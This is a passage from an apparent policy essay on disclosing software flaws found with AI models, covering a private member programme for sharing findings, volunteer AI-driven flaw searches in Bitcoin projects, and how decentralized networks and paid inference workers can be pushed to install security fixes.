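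The dates come from Anthropic's own records, though, and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. To prove when an entry appeared, an outsider therefore needs a saved copy of the ledger, just as a site owner needs an old root to check a certificate log.

### Findings shared only among members

Some findings go first to a private group. In 2026 Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos, a model that is particularly good at finding flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Members originally had to keep their findings within the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that in May Anthropic began letting members share them with regulators, open-source maintainers or the public if they follow the usual rules for responsible disclosure.

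The objection to such a pool is that its members, who in Anderson's terms get to search first, can protect themselves while other users of the same software stay exposed. The early members were around 50 technology and finance companies and the Pentagon, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. Few of them are comparable to a person who runs a node at home. Regulators had privately pressed for findings to be shared outside the programme, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

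A small group has some advantages, though. The members had asked for confidentiality, and a company that finds a hole in its own systems has good reason not to tell 49 others. Each additional recipient could also leak the finding. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the programme grew in June to about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, and that the first members had found over 10,000 serious flaws. If each member has a 1 percent chance of leaking a finding, the chance that at least one does is 39 percent with 50 members and 78 percent with 150.

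The change in May leaves the choice with the members, so outsiders still depend on their goodwill. A stricter rule would require members to report any flaw in shared software to its maintainers at once, and let them keep a flaw private only if it is in their own systems.

A decentralized network can't easily join a pool like this. Its developers could join on its behalf, but nobody can vouch for thousands of anonymous operators, some of whom would profit from attacking the rest. The developers may also run nodes or hold tokens, in which case they would learn of a flaw before their competitors.

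The alternative is for volunteers to search for the flaws. *The End of Long Embargoes*, a newsletter post by In Bitcoin We Trust, describes 16 developers who ran AI models over 390 Bitcoin-related projects for 27.5 hours in July 2026 and got 4,962 possible flaws, 85 of them rated critical. Raw findings like these usually include many false alarms. The post claims that within days of the private reports, attackers independently found one of these flaws, in the payment program BTCPay Server, and began to steal from merchants. This would be a striking case of rediscovery, but a leaked report could look the same from outside.

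### Upgrading a network that nobody runs

Apple can install a fix for its Private Cloud Compute software on every server, whereas Bitcoin's developers can only publish an update and wait for node operators to install it. Swire counted this dependence on operators as a reason to disclose, but the longer operators take to update, the longer attackers can exploit a public flaw.

Developers can make upgrading easier by fixing flaws in a small update to the version an operator already runs, instead of requiring a new major version. Bitcoin Core now does this for easily discoverable flaws, but it supports only the three newest major versions. Support for 29.x ended on 27 October 2026, the day the first release with the fix for CVE-2026-117348 came out, so operators running 29.x never got a small update with the fix. They have to install a newer major version, which can involve converting their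 stored data.

A network could also refuse connections from outdated software, but nodes announce their own version and can lie about it. In one of the three flaws that Bitcoin Core published in October, the attacker's node pretended to use an old version of the protocol. Attestation would be harder to fake, at least until someone extracts the key. Someone must also decide which versions the network accepts, which gives them considerable power over a system that isn't supposed to have an operator.

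Networks that pay their workers can also encourage upgrades by no longer paying those who don't install them. But upgrading may put a worker's pay at risk. Karvonen and colleagues found that two popular programs for running the same model can produce measurably different results. If a security fix changes the order of a calculation, a worker who installs it promptly may get different results from the verifier and fail the check, while one who keeps the vulnerable version passes.

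Verifiers can prevent this by testing the new version before its release and accepting results from both versions for a limited period. They should set a separate, narrow tolerance for each version, rather than one wide enough to cover both, and have workers state in advance which version they are running.
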